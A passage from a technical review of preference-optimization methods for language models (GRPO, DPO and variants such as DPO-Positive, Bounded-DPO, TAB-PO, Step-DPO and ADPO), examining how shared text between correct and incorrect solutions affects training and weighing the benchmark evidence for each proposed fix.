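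To check their theory, the researchers summed the terms for each problem and ranked the problems by the total. Among 57 AIME problems, five of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten whose correct solutions gained least, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. Among 47 MATH problems, the overlap was six out of ten, compared with about two by chance. This is a good result for a score that considers only the output matrix and hidden states, but it missed half of the ten worst AIME problems. The study compares the score only with a random ranking, so it does not show whether edit distance or length would have done as well.

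### Reducing the penalty on the harmful tokens

If these tokens cause the problem, removing their penalties should help more than removing the penalties on an equal number of random tokens. In the single-update test, when the researchers removed the penalty on the high-scoring tokens, the correct solutions gained more than under ordinary GRPO on all problems. Removing it on randomly selected tokens brought only modest gains. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because the researchers intervened on the tokens.

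For full training runs, they reduced the penalty instead of always removing it. The reduction depends on how many of a problem's solutions are correct. If half are correct, the selected tokens have no penalty, and if six of eight are correct, they keep half of it. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Training data | GRPO | Reduced penalty | Gain |
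|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaler | 37.80 | 39.60 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 | 2.42 |

All five averages improved, but the gains are small and uneven. The 3B model's average rose the most, because its accuracy on AMC, a benchmark of competition problems, went from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems, so the improvement amounts to five more correct answers. Those five answers add 2.5 points to the model's average, which is more than its overall gain. The model did slightly worse on MATH500 and worse on Olympiad problems.

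Both the choice of tokens and the size of the penalty reduction matter. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary GRPO averaged 41.14%. Training without any penalties averaged 39.84%, and reducing the penalty on all incorrect tokens averaged 40.00%. With the selected tokens, a second rule for the size of the reduction averaged 40.60%, and a third averaged 42.66%, the best result for this model.

In the single-update tests, removing all penalties generally raised the probability of the sampled correct solutions the most, but it lowered accuracy after training. A higher probability for correct solutions therefore doesn't always bring higher accuracy. The penalties also teach the model what to avoid, including wrong solutions it would otherwise still produce.

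### Search agents that start the same way

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, a December 2025 study partly by the same researchers, tracks how the similarity between correct and incorrect responses changes during training. The models in the study answer questions with a search engine. A model writes a query, reads the returned documents, and then either searches again or answers. Correct and incorrect attempts often begin with an equally good search and differ only in what the model does with the results.

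In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. They counted the first search in an incorrect attempt as correct if it returned the same documents as the first search in a correct attempt. The share of incorrect attempts with a correct first search was low at the start of training and rose to about 60% by step 140. As the model became better at searching, its failed attempts contained more correct text, which GRPO penalized along with the wrong answers.

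Meanwhile, the log-probability of correct responses was roughly constant at first, declined slowly from step 60 to step 120 although rewards were still rising, and then dropped sharply. The researchers repeated the single-update test on the first 50 training questions, excluding those with only correct or only incorrect attempts. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the remaining questions. The gradients then grew until training collapsed.

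This timing fits the idea that similarity does harm, but both trends could come from longer training. The researchers also point to a second cause: the returned documents are unlike the model's own text, so the model is less confident in what it writes after them. This effect grows with the number of searches. Low-probability tokens have larger gradients, which can lower the probability of correct responses further. The researchers did not vary similarity while holding confidence fixed, so they can't separate the two causes.

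Its remedy acts on the fall in probability, whatever the cause. When an update makes an action in a correct response, such as a search query, less likely, the remedy adds a penalty to only the tokens that lost probability. It also protects responses with a weight of zero. The remedy resembles DPO-Positive, except that it compares the model with its state just before the update instead of with a frozen reference model.

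A strong enough penalty prevented training from collapsing, while a weak one only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.336 to 0.441 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model. The lower scores are GRPO results from an earlier paper, taken from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The gains therefore include the benefit of longer training and don't show how much of the problem was due to similar text.

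### From GRPO to DPO

A single update is almost the same in GRPO and DPO. If GRPO samples two solutions and only one is correct, the correct one gets a weight of +1 and the other gets −1. Without clipping or other constraints, the update follows g⁺ − g⁻, as in DPO, and differs only in size. Deng and colleagues' coefficients therefore apply directly to a DPO pair.

The shared prefix also cancels in GRPO if every solution in the group has it, since the weights sum to zero, but it may not cancel if only some do. Suppose three of the six correct solutions and both incorrect ones start with the same search query. The weight on that query is 3 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, or about −1.7, so GRPO lowers its probability. In a DPO pair where both solutions start with the query, it would cancel. Part of the search agents' problem may therefore be specific to GRPO, although differently worded queries that return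 the same documents would not cancel in DPO either.

GRPO samples new solutions from the current model throughout training, so a mistake becomes rarer in the training data as the model makes it less often. DPO keeps the same rejected solution and can continue lowering its probability long after the model has stopped making that mistake. This strengthens the squeezing effect, and when the solutions differ by only one token, the weight c may stay too high to limit it.

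GRPO can also raise several correct solutions to the same problem at once, and these may support each other, but a DPO pair has only one chosen solution. So the share of problems with stalled or falling probabilities and the accuracy gains from reducing penalties can't be used as estimates for DPO. Solutions sampled by GRPO also lack the long, unbroken suffix of a corrupted pair.

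## Training runs that change the loss

Most proposed remedies keep the pairs and change the DPO loss. DPO-Positive penalizes a drop in the probability of the whole chosen response, prefix masking excludes only the shared opening from the loss, and other methods weight individual token positions. If correct solutions become less probable because of shared text, these changes should help more when the two solutions are nearly identical.

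### The DPO-Positive penalty

Yuan and colleagues write the DPO-Positive loss for one pair as

−log σ(βM − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x)))

The last term is the penalty. It is zero while the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, and it grows by λ for every nat that the response falls below that level. When the penalty is active, the update follows

(1 + λ/β)g⁺ − g⁻

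so the chosen gradient has 1 + λ/β times its usual weight. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is 6.

The prefix gradients cancel in plain DPO, but the extra weight leaves a remainder of λ/β, so the update directly raises the probability of every prefix token. For the suffix token with probability 0.9 in the correct solution and 0.6 in the corrupted one, again with shared logits, the chosen gradient adds 0.015 units to its log-probability in the correct solution, and the rejected gradient subtracts 0.06. The chosen gradient needs four times its usual weight to offset the rejected gradient, so the token stops losing probability once λ/β exceeds 3. For a token with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, λ/β only has to exceed 1.

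The penalty allows the chosen response to fall below the reference level, but the rejected response then has to fall further to make up for it. In plain DPO, the loss stays the same if both lose one nat. With a factor of 6, the rejected response has to lose six nats for every nat the chosen one loses. In the three-token example, when the shared token is lowered, the correct solution loses 0.045 units and the corrupted one loses 0.18, a ratio of 1 to 4. This lowers the DPO loss but raises the DPO-Positive loss.

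The penalty also depends only on the response's total log-probability. Suppose the probability of "=" in the pencil prefix drops from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the total by 0.59 nats, while the probability of the correct number rises from 0.6 to 1, which raises it by 0.51. The solution is then only 0.08 nats below its reference level, so the penalty is small even though "=" has become much less likely. If DPO keeps pushing the chosen response down, its probability should settle near the reference level, because the penalty applies only below that level.

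*Rethinking DPO* instead applies λ to the log-ratio after scaling by β, which makes the factor 1 + λ. Its runs use λ = 5 and β = 0.1, so the factor is 6, whereas the same values in Yuan and colleagues' version would give 51. In the earlier example with 40 suffix tokens, a factor of 6 raises the correct solution by 3.2 units and the corrupted one by 1.3. A factor of 51 raises them by about 42 and 90 units, so the corrupted solution gains more than the correct one until the penalty switches off.

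### Comparisons with plain DPO

*Rethinking DPO* compares four losses on Qwen2.5 models. For reasoning, its authors trained the 0.5B model on UltraInteract, a dataset of 220,000 examples, and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. For instruction following, they trained the 0.5B and 7B models on UltraFeedback and tested them on the 541 prompts of IFEval. The scores are percentages:

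| Loss | GSM8K, 0.5B | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.91 | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, DPO-Positive solved 21 more than DPO, a difference of 1.6 points. This could easily be chance, because each score comes from a single run and the choice of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Each run used the learning rate that worked best for its loss. On IFEval, DPO-Positive was ahead with the small model and slightly behind with the large one.

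The GSM8K comparison does not include edit distances for the UltraInteract pairs or the log-probabilities of correct solutions during training. So even if the gain is real, it may have nothing to do with how similar the two solutions in each pair are.

### Bounded-DPO and the likelihood term

*Rethinking DPO* mainly objects that DPO-Positive can still approach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without making the chosen response more probable. The paper illustrates this with a small network that assigns probabilities to four responses for each of four prompts. DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but for one prompt the chosen response stayed almost exactly at its reference level. Some responses outside the training pairs also kept too much probability.

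The same weakness did not appear in their language model experiment. When they trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO-Positive raised the chosen log-probabilities and lowered the rejected ones. It also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did. Its KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) was 240, compared with 372 for DPO.

Another common remedy adds −α log π(y⁺|x) to the DPO loss, which is ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. This term keeps its full weight while DPO's weight c shrinks. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the chosen gradient has 21 times the weight of the rejected one at the first update, and 84 times when c has fallen to 0.12. In the 100-epoch run, the added term pushed chosen probabilities towards 100%. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the resulting model wrote a long chain of unrelated fractions, while the DPO-Positive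 model calculated 12 − 3 as 8 and answered 0.8. But this is a single problem, and 100 epochs is an extreme amount of training.

Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the margin with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻|x) = λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻|x)

Here λ is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 in the main runs. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻|x), so the benefit of making the rejected response less likely keeps shrinking.

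All of these losses give the chosen gradient more weight than the rejected one. The table shows the ratio of the two weights, which is always 1 in DPO:

| Loss | Ratio of chosen to rejected weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 1 + λ/β below the reference level, otherwise 1 | 6 for λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 1 + α/(βc) | 21 at the first update |
| Bounded-DPO | 1 + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻)/(λπ(y⁻)) | 2 at first, 11 once the rejected response is a tenth as probable |

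The ratio must be above 4 for the suffix token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If those probabilities stay roughly the same, Bounded-DPO reaches this ratio when the rejected solution is a third as probable as it was at the start. The shared prefix also no longer cancels when the ratio is anything other than 1.

For a single pair, Bounded-DPO guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half with λ = 0.5, if every step lowers the loss. In the earlier calculation for the corrupted pencil pair, plain DPO reduced the correct solution to 24%. The guarantee doesn't cover thousands of pairs trained together, because an update for one pair can raise the loss on another.

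### Masking the shared prefix

Yin and colleagues tested their prefix mask in a series of training runs that started from a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on correct reasoning paths. Ordinary DPO damaged this model badly. On a 500-problem version of MATH, the share of outputs without a final answer rose from 5.4% to 31.8%, and on Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles, it rose from 1.8% to 93.6%. They then made four changes, each on top of the previous ones. The table shows accuracy in percent:

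| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 87.4 | 51.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 86.2 | 41.8 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| + shorter correct solutions | 86.8 | 28.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| + conservative DPO | 87.5 | 48.6 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| + likelihood term | 86.8 | 48.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| + prefix mask | 87.2 | 51.0 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

Adding the mask raised the MATH score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and the Blocksworld score by 4 points. The score on AIME, which has 60 questions, fell slightly, and results on multilingual instruction following were mixed. In exact arithmetic, the mask changes nothing in plain or conservative DPO, so any real gain must have another cause.

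One candidate is the likelihood term, which was already in the loss before Yin and colleagues added the mask. Unlike DPO, this term trains directly on the shared prefix. They describe the mask as a change to the DPO loss. If their code also applied it to the likelihood term, the model would no longer get supervised training on the prefix, and if the term is an average over tokens, the remaining tokens would count for more. These effects would be unrelated to any flaw in how DPO treats shared text.

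Rounding could also make a difference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 128 and 256 are one unit apart. If the code stored a log-probability near −200 in this format, it could be off by up to half a nat. Leaving out the prefix would bring the sum closer to zero and so reduce the possible error. Training software often avoids this rounding error by summing in 32 bits.

The group had also picked pairs with short shared prefixes, which leaves little for the mask to cover. They made this choice before adding the mask, so it can't explain the last row of the table, but it may have contributed to the overall results.

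Noise alone could explain the result. The standard error is 2.2 points at an accuracy of about 50% on 500 problems, and Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs. In their runs without a mask, MATH accuracy rose by 1.4 points when they changed the weight α of the likelihood term from 1 to 0.5.

Conservative DPO made a much larger difference on MATH, with a gain of 20.6 points. It replaces the gradient weight c with c − ε, where ε is the assumed share of wrong labels, so the update stops when c falls to ε and reverses if c falls further. With ε = 0.1, the update stops at a scaled margin βM of 2.2. Capping the margin this way could help with near-identical pairs, where plain DPO keeps pushing up the odds at a single position. But it also limits overtraining on any other pair, and Yin and colleagues did not test which of these effects mattered.

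The mask also doesn't cover the tokens after the first difference. In the example with 23 cm and 28 cm, the words "answer is:" appear in both solutions after that point and still count toward the loss. If the DPO-Positive argument is right, these tokens cause the harm. Even with all four changes, the model did no better on GSM8K or MATH than before DPO.

### Protecting uncertain tokens

Fodeh and colleagues tested their remedy, TAB-PO, on their near-identical JSON outputs, though some pairs differ more because the rejected output has a whole record added or removed. The task is information extraction rather than arithmetic. A wrong label for one phrase probably does little to change how predictable the following brackets and field names are, whereas a wrong product can make the next line of a calculation less predictable.

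TAB-PO adds a supervised term to the DPO loss for tokens of the chosen output that the model currently gives a probability below a threshold τ, including those in the shared prefix. The term is λ times the average negative log-probability of these tokens. In the standard setting, τ is 0.87, and λ and β are both 0.5.

In the pencil problem, the correct number starts at probability 0.6 and would get this extra training immediately, while suffix tokens at 0.9 would get it only after falling below 0.87. Averaging over the uncertain tokens weakens the protection when many tokens need it. A single uncertain token has a supervised weight of 0.5, twice the initial DPO weight βc of 0.25, but with twelve uncertain tokens, each has a weight of about 0.04.

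The group trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three random seeds each. They tested them on clinical messages (PV-Miner) and scientific texts (SciERC). The table shows the average change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, relative to the fine-tuned models before preference training:

| Loss | PV-Miner codes | PV-Miner sub-codes | SciERC relations | SciERC coreference |
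|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.3 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

TAB-PO beat the best of six other methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. Its gains are much larger than those in the mathematics studies, and they appear for every model on these four scores.

But the comparison doesn't include DPO with an ordinary likelihood term or further supervised training on the same correct records. TAB-PO gives the model extra training on the tokens of correct outputs that it predicts with the least certainty, which could raise F1 even if DPO had never harmed those tokens. Comparing TAB-PO with these two baselines would show how much selecting uncertain tokens contributes.

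The ablations on the 3B Llama model are also hard to interpret. With τ = 0.25, F1 on PV-Miner sub-codes dropped to 48.6, compared with 70.7 for plain DPO and 78.1 for standard TAB-PO. This setting should protect few tokens, so its results should be close to plain DPO. Perhaps concentrating the whole supervised weight on a few very improbable tokens makes training unstable, or the plain DPO run used other settings. Reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the sub-code score by only 1.1 points, so even a weak supervised term preserved most of the gain.

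Fodeh and colleagues also tracked how much of the gradient went to tokens that decide whether a record is correct, to JSON punctuation, and to other text such as field names. With DPO and its variants, a visible share went to punctuation and field names. TAB-PO shifted more of the gradient to the tokens that decide correctness, and its supervised term was most active on those tokens, especially early in training.

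These measurements confirm that TAB-PO redirects the gradient, but not that the gradient on punctuation was harmful. When the group gave the deciding tokens more weight in the loss, on top of standard TAB-PO, F1 scores rose by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. The group also reports the margin between the two outputs, but that margin can grow even while the chosen tokens become less likely, which TAB-PO is supposed to prevent.

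Similarity between paired responses does not fully explain IPO's performance, which differed widely between two datasets that both have many near-identical pairs. IPO, which uses a fixed target margin, collapsed on PV-Miner, where the 70B model's F1 on codes fell from 83.7 before preference training to 8.5. On SciERC relations and coreference, IPO stayed within about 3 points of the fine-tuned models.

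### A separate loss for each position

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, give each position its own loss. With aₖ as the log-probability gain of the k-th token over the reference model, the token-level version of their loss is

−Σ log σ(β(aₖ⁺ − aₖ⁻)), summed over the positions k

DPO sums over positions, then applies the log-sigmoid once. The new loss, ADPO, gives each position its own weight, σ(−β(aₖ⁺ − aₖ⁻)). One very improbable token in the rejected solution reduces the loss only at its own position, so it can no longer provide the whole margin.

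For near-identical pairs, the first update is the same as in DPO because every weight starts at one half, so the suffix argument still applies. The two losses differ later in training. Suppose β is 1, the wrong number has contributed 5 nats to the margin, and each of twelve suffix tokens has contributed 0.1. DPO then gives every position a weight of 0.002. ADPO gives the wrong number 0.007 and each suffix token 0.475, so it keeps training on the suffix after it has nearly stopped training on the error. If shared suffixes cause the damage, ADPO should make it worse for corrupted pairs.

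Oi and colleagues trained on GSM8K with correct and incorrect solutions, but they do not report edit distances. Their main version divides each solution into 256 parts, as equal as possible, and compares the parts in order. If the two solutions differ in length, a prefix token can fall into different parts and have different weights, so the prefix may stop cancelling after the first update. The table shows accuracy in percent:

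| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.37 | 68.08 | 18.00 | 21.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.03 | 78.32 | 39.80 | 41.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.96 | 88.10 | 53.80 | 55.40 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.78 | 69.98 | 32.00 | 33.40 |

The standard deviations over three training runs were at most 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH500, so all eight gains are larger than the variation between runs. However, the gains depend on the settings. With β = 0.5 instead of 1, Qwen-3-8B scored 87.87% on GSM8K with DPO and 88.10% with ADPO. With one part per token, ADPO gave Llama-3-8B a higher score than DPO on GSM8K but the same 18% on MATH500.

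ADPO also raised the log-probabilities of correct solutions more consistently than DPO did. For these pairs, at least, changing how positions share the margin was enough to do this, without a likelihood term or special protection for shared text. A likely reason is that a position where the correct solution has not yet gained keeps a high weight, even when the total margin is already large.

Oi and colleagues also tested a method by Lin and colleagues that estimates which tokens of an incorrect solution are critical to the mistake and reduces the penalty on the others. This is closer to a direct test of whether DPO should penalize the error and spare the correct text around it. The method beat DPO on GSM8K with all four models, by 0.2 to 5.1 points, but did worse than DPO on MATH500 with two of them. It also used twice the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the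 reduced penalty.

An optimal-transport method presented at ACL 2025 does the opposite and gives more weight to similar tokens. Optimal transport matches the elements of two sets so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. For long chat responses, this weighting could reduce the influence of irrelevant differences in content or style. In a corrupted solution, however, the closest matches are the shared tokens. Extra weight on the prefix makes no difference if the weight is equal in both solutions, but extra weight on the suffix strengthens the updates that DPO-Positive is supposed to counteract. Methods that favour similar tokens and methods that favour the deciding ones may therefore suit different kinds of pairs.

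### Whether the fixes help more on similar pairs

If small edit distances cause the problem, DPO-Positive should improve on DPO more when the responses are nearly identical. The available results don't show this pattern. On the JSON records of Fodeh and colleagues, DPO-Positive beat DPO by an average of 0.3 to 0.8 points on the four scores above. In *Rethinking DPO*, it beat DPO by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on IFEval with the small model, but was 0.3 points behind on IFEval with the large one. These comparisons use different models and metrics, so they can't rule out a moderate effect of similarity.

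In the JSON results, the 14B Qwen model's DPO and DPO-Positive scores on PV-Miner differ by at most 0.05 points. The two losses differ only when the model being trained gives the chosen output a lower probability than the reference model does. So either this rarely happened, despite the similar pairs, or the penalty was too weak to matter, or the lost probability had little effect on F1. The chosen outputs' log-probabilities would help distinguish these explanations, but Fodeh and colleagues do not report them for the DPO baselines.

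TAB-PO's larger gains don't show whether similarity between the correct and rejected records matters either, because its supervised term never uses the rejected output. At the same model parameters, the term would be the same if the rejected record were completely different from the correct one. Repeating the comparison with such records would test whether similarity matters. Training on the supervised term alone would show how much of the gain requires pairs.

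## Training runs that change the pairs

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change the pairs, for example by keeping the shared prefix and cutting both solutions off soon after they diverge. If the shared text after an error makes correct solutions less probable, shorter pairs should prevent this without a penalty or a mask.

### Cutting both solutions after one step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) made about 10,000 such pairs in *Step-DPO*. A model solved problems with known answers, numbering its steps, and the researchers kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person found the first wrong step, which became the rejected response. The model then continued several times from the correct steps before the error. If a new attempt reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen response.

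The prompt consists of the problem and the correct steps, and the loss is ordinary DPO on the two competing steps. Because the terms for a shared prefix cancel, DPO would give the same loss on the two solutions cut off after the differing step. In the pencil problem, both solutions would end at the full stop after the first product.

Lai and colleagues argue that plain DPO helps little with mathematics because rejecting a whole solution also rejects the correct steps before the error. This can happen when the two solutions word their correct steps differently, but not when those steps are identical, because their terms then cancel.

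Cutting the solutions also concentrates training on the error, because the same margin has to come from fewer positions. The probability of the wrong number then has to fall further before the weight c shrinks, so Step-DPO could beat DPO even if shared suffixes were harmless.

The direct comparison used 5,000 training examples. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Step-DPO |
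|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 0.8-point gap between the two methods on the small model could be chance. On the large model, the gap is 1.6 points. Plain DPO didn't damage either model, so these runs can't show whether Step-DPO prevents collapse.

The results count against the idea that a long shared prefix is harmful in itself. If two solutions share four 30-token steps and differ only in a fifth step of the same length, their normalized edit distance is at most 20%. The researchers trained their 7B models on the full set of pairs eight times, and accuracy on MATH still rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points. They also plot the margin during training, but a margin can grow while the chosen step becomes less likely.

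They also compared chosen steps from GPT-4, which corrected the wrong steps, with chosen steps from the model's own attempts. Qwen2-7B reached 55.1% with GPT-4's steps and 55.8% with its own. They attribute the difference to the low probability that the model assigns to GPT-4's wording.

### Reruns, and a weight for every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, compared Step-DPO and plain DPO on four fine-tuned models. (This is not the group that corrupted single steps.) The scores are again percentages on MATH:

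| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

The paper calls the Step-DPO gains minimal, but the gains for DeepSeekMath and Qwen2, 1.2 and 1.0 points, match those in the original report. For these two, the group evaluated the models that Lai and colleagues had released, and all four scores were about a point lower than in the original paper. The group trained the other two models on the published Step-DPO data, with chosen steps that those models had not generated, and the results were mixed.

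The results for plain DPO are harder to reconcile. It raised Qwen2-7B's score by 0.2 points in the original experiment but lowered the same fine-tuned model's score by 33.9 points here. (The paper's table gives the drop as 23.9, a subtraction error.) On GSM8K, the score fell from 88.3% to 27.3%.

The difference probably comes from the pairs and the settings. For their own method, Xu, Mao and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and paired each of the four best-scored correct ones with each of the four worst-scored incorrect ones, giving 16 pairs. They set β to 0.05, compared with the 0.4 that Lai and colleagues used for Step-DPO on this model, so the unscaled margin must be eight times as large to give the same scaled margin. If they trained the DPO baseline in the same way, it received many more updates than Lai's and could move much further from the reference model. The worst of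 32 solutions is also unlikely to be a near copy of a correct one, so small edit distances are a poor explanation for this collapse.

Full-Step-DPO criticizes Step-DPO for learning only from the first error and ignoring every other step. It also describes Step-DPO as more a way of constructing data than a new loss, which fits the equivalence with truncated DPO. Full-Step-DPO instead keeps the full solutions and gives each step its own weight. A process reward model, a second network that scores individual steps, gives each step a score r. A step's weight is proportional to exp(γr) in the chosen solution and to exp(−γr) in the rejected one, and the weights in each solution add up to one.

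With these weights, the shared prefix no longer cancels. Suppose two three-step solutions share their first step. Every step scores 0.9 except the last two of the rejected solution, which score 0.1. With the group's γ of 0.5, the shared step has a weight of 0.33 in the chosen solution and 0.25 in the rejected one. The net weight is 0.08, so the update directly makes the shared step more probable.

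The gains may not all come from the step scores. The group describes the limit γ = 0 as plain DPO, but each step's weight would then be one over the number of steps. A rejected solution with eight steps would count no more than a chosen one with four, whereas in plain DPO its additional steps add gradient terms. This averaging alone could make training more stable. But accuracy was highest at an intermediate γ, which suggests that the scores help too.

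### Pairs of single tokens

Truncation can go further and leave one token in each response. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) did this for phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. They looked for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the model's chance of reaching a correct answer.

The researchers estimate the chance of a correct answer from a given point in a solution by having the model complete the solution many times from there and counting how many answers are correct. In one example, GPT-4o solves a MATH problem 31% of the time. The researchers sampled 529 completions after each token of one solution. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made a solution that would probably have failed likely to succeed. A later token with a probability of 0.12 made failure more likely again. If this solution were the chosen response in ordinary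 DPO, training would reward both tokens, and the less probable one would have the larger gradient.

Sampling after every token takes a lot of compute, so the search works by bisection. It compares the success rate before and after a stretch of text. If the change is below a threshold, it drops the stretch. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each half. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem 60% of the time from the start, and 95% of the time once it has written 36. With a threshold of 0.2, the search finds token 5 after estimating the success rate at six positions instead of 18. The search can miss a pivotal token if a rise and a fall within the same stretch cancel out.

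The prompt for the new pair is the problem plus the text before the pivotal token. The chosen response is a single token that raises the success rate, here 36, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it, such as 38. The group uses only problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because easier and harder ones rarely have pivotal tokens.

Such pairs have no suffix. By Yuan and colleagues' Corollary 2, the chosen token should gain probability if only the last layer learns, but the experiments with "No" and "Never" show that it can lose probability in a full network. Abdin and colleagues give benchmark scores, which don't show what happened to the chosen tokens. The table compares phi-4 after fine-tuning, after DPO on one-token pairs, after DPO on full-length pairs, and after both rounds:

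| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | One-token pairs | Full-length pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

One-token pairs added 3.4 points on MATH and full-length pairs only 0.5. This shows that one-token pairs can work at scale, but not that their length caused the larger gain, because the two rounds also differed in their data and labeling. The one-token round used about 250,000 pairs, 31% of them from mathematics and 53% from multiple-choice questions, with labels based on checked answers. The full-length round used about 840,000 pairs from varied prompts, with responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4, and GPT-4o as the judge.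 A test of length would use the same sampled solutions twice, once in full and once reduced to the pivotal token.

A pivotal token does not have to be a mistake. In one example, the model can clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but the model makes fewer errors when it cross-multiplies, so cross-multiplying becomes the chosen option. Training on the pair teaches the model to prefer methods it can carry out reliably.

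### Other ways to place the difference

*GPO* (2025) also looks for critical points but compares whole steps. It reports that DPO on pairs branching at critical steps beat ordinary DPO on all seven listed scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. The two largest gains, both from 20.00% to 26.67%, would each be only two extra problems solved on a test of 30.

The paper also has a theorem that DPO on step pairs with a common prefix has the same optimum as training the model on its own sampled steps, weighted by exp(A/β), where A is a step's advantage, or how much it improves the expected outcome. If the success rate is 60% before the model writes the number, 95% after 36 and 5% after 38, the advantages are +0.35 and −0.55. With β = 0.5, the odds of 36 against 38 would rise from 2:1 to about 12:1 and stop there. They stop only if the labels sometimes favour the worse step, in proportion to the advantages.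 If the labels always favour 36, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds grow.

*CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for the first error explores too few of the possible solutions, and adds advantage estimates to the DPO loss. CausalFlow, one of the methods in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs it with a corrected version. Step-Controlled DPO, as described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), instead generates errors at steps that the developer picks in advance.

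The name Step-DPO is also used more loosely now. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for a baseline in which a process reward model labels the steps and DPO compares chains that diverge at one step. If those chains continue to the final answer, the baseline trains on the later steps that Lai and colleagues had cut.

### Do shared steps shrink the margin?

Adding shared steps to the start of a pair doesn't change its margin, because the terms for a shared prefix cancel. This contradicts the claim by Liao and colleagues, who keep complete solutions from a tree, that shared steps lower the margin. A pair with less differing text may have a smaller margin than one with more, but a small margin also keeps c high, so DPO continues to train on the pair.

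Their similarity weights, which rise to 2 for identical steps, can't change anything in a shared prefix either. For the corrupted pencil pair, they have the unintended effect of giving the step with the actual error slightly less weight than the second and third steps. Those two steps get the full weight of 2 because their text is identical, and their terms are not zero because they follow different numbers. For the sampled pencil pair, all three steps are so similar that the weighting has nearly the same effect as doubling β.

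The ablation fits this analysis. TPO also replaces the single pair with a ranked list of ten solutions, and the group removed each component in turn. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.23 | 69.48 |
| DPO | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| TPO without the ranked list | 51.99 | 72.16 |
| TPO without step weights | 54.00 | 73.11 |
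| TPO | 54.43 | 73.36 |

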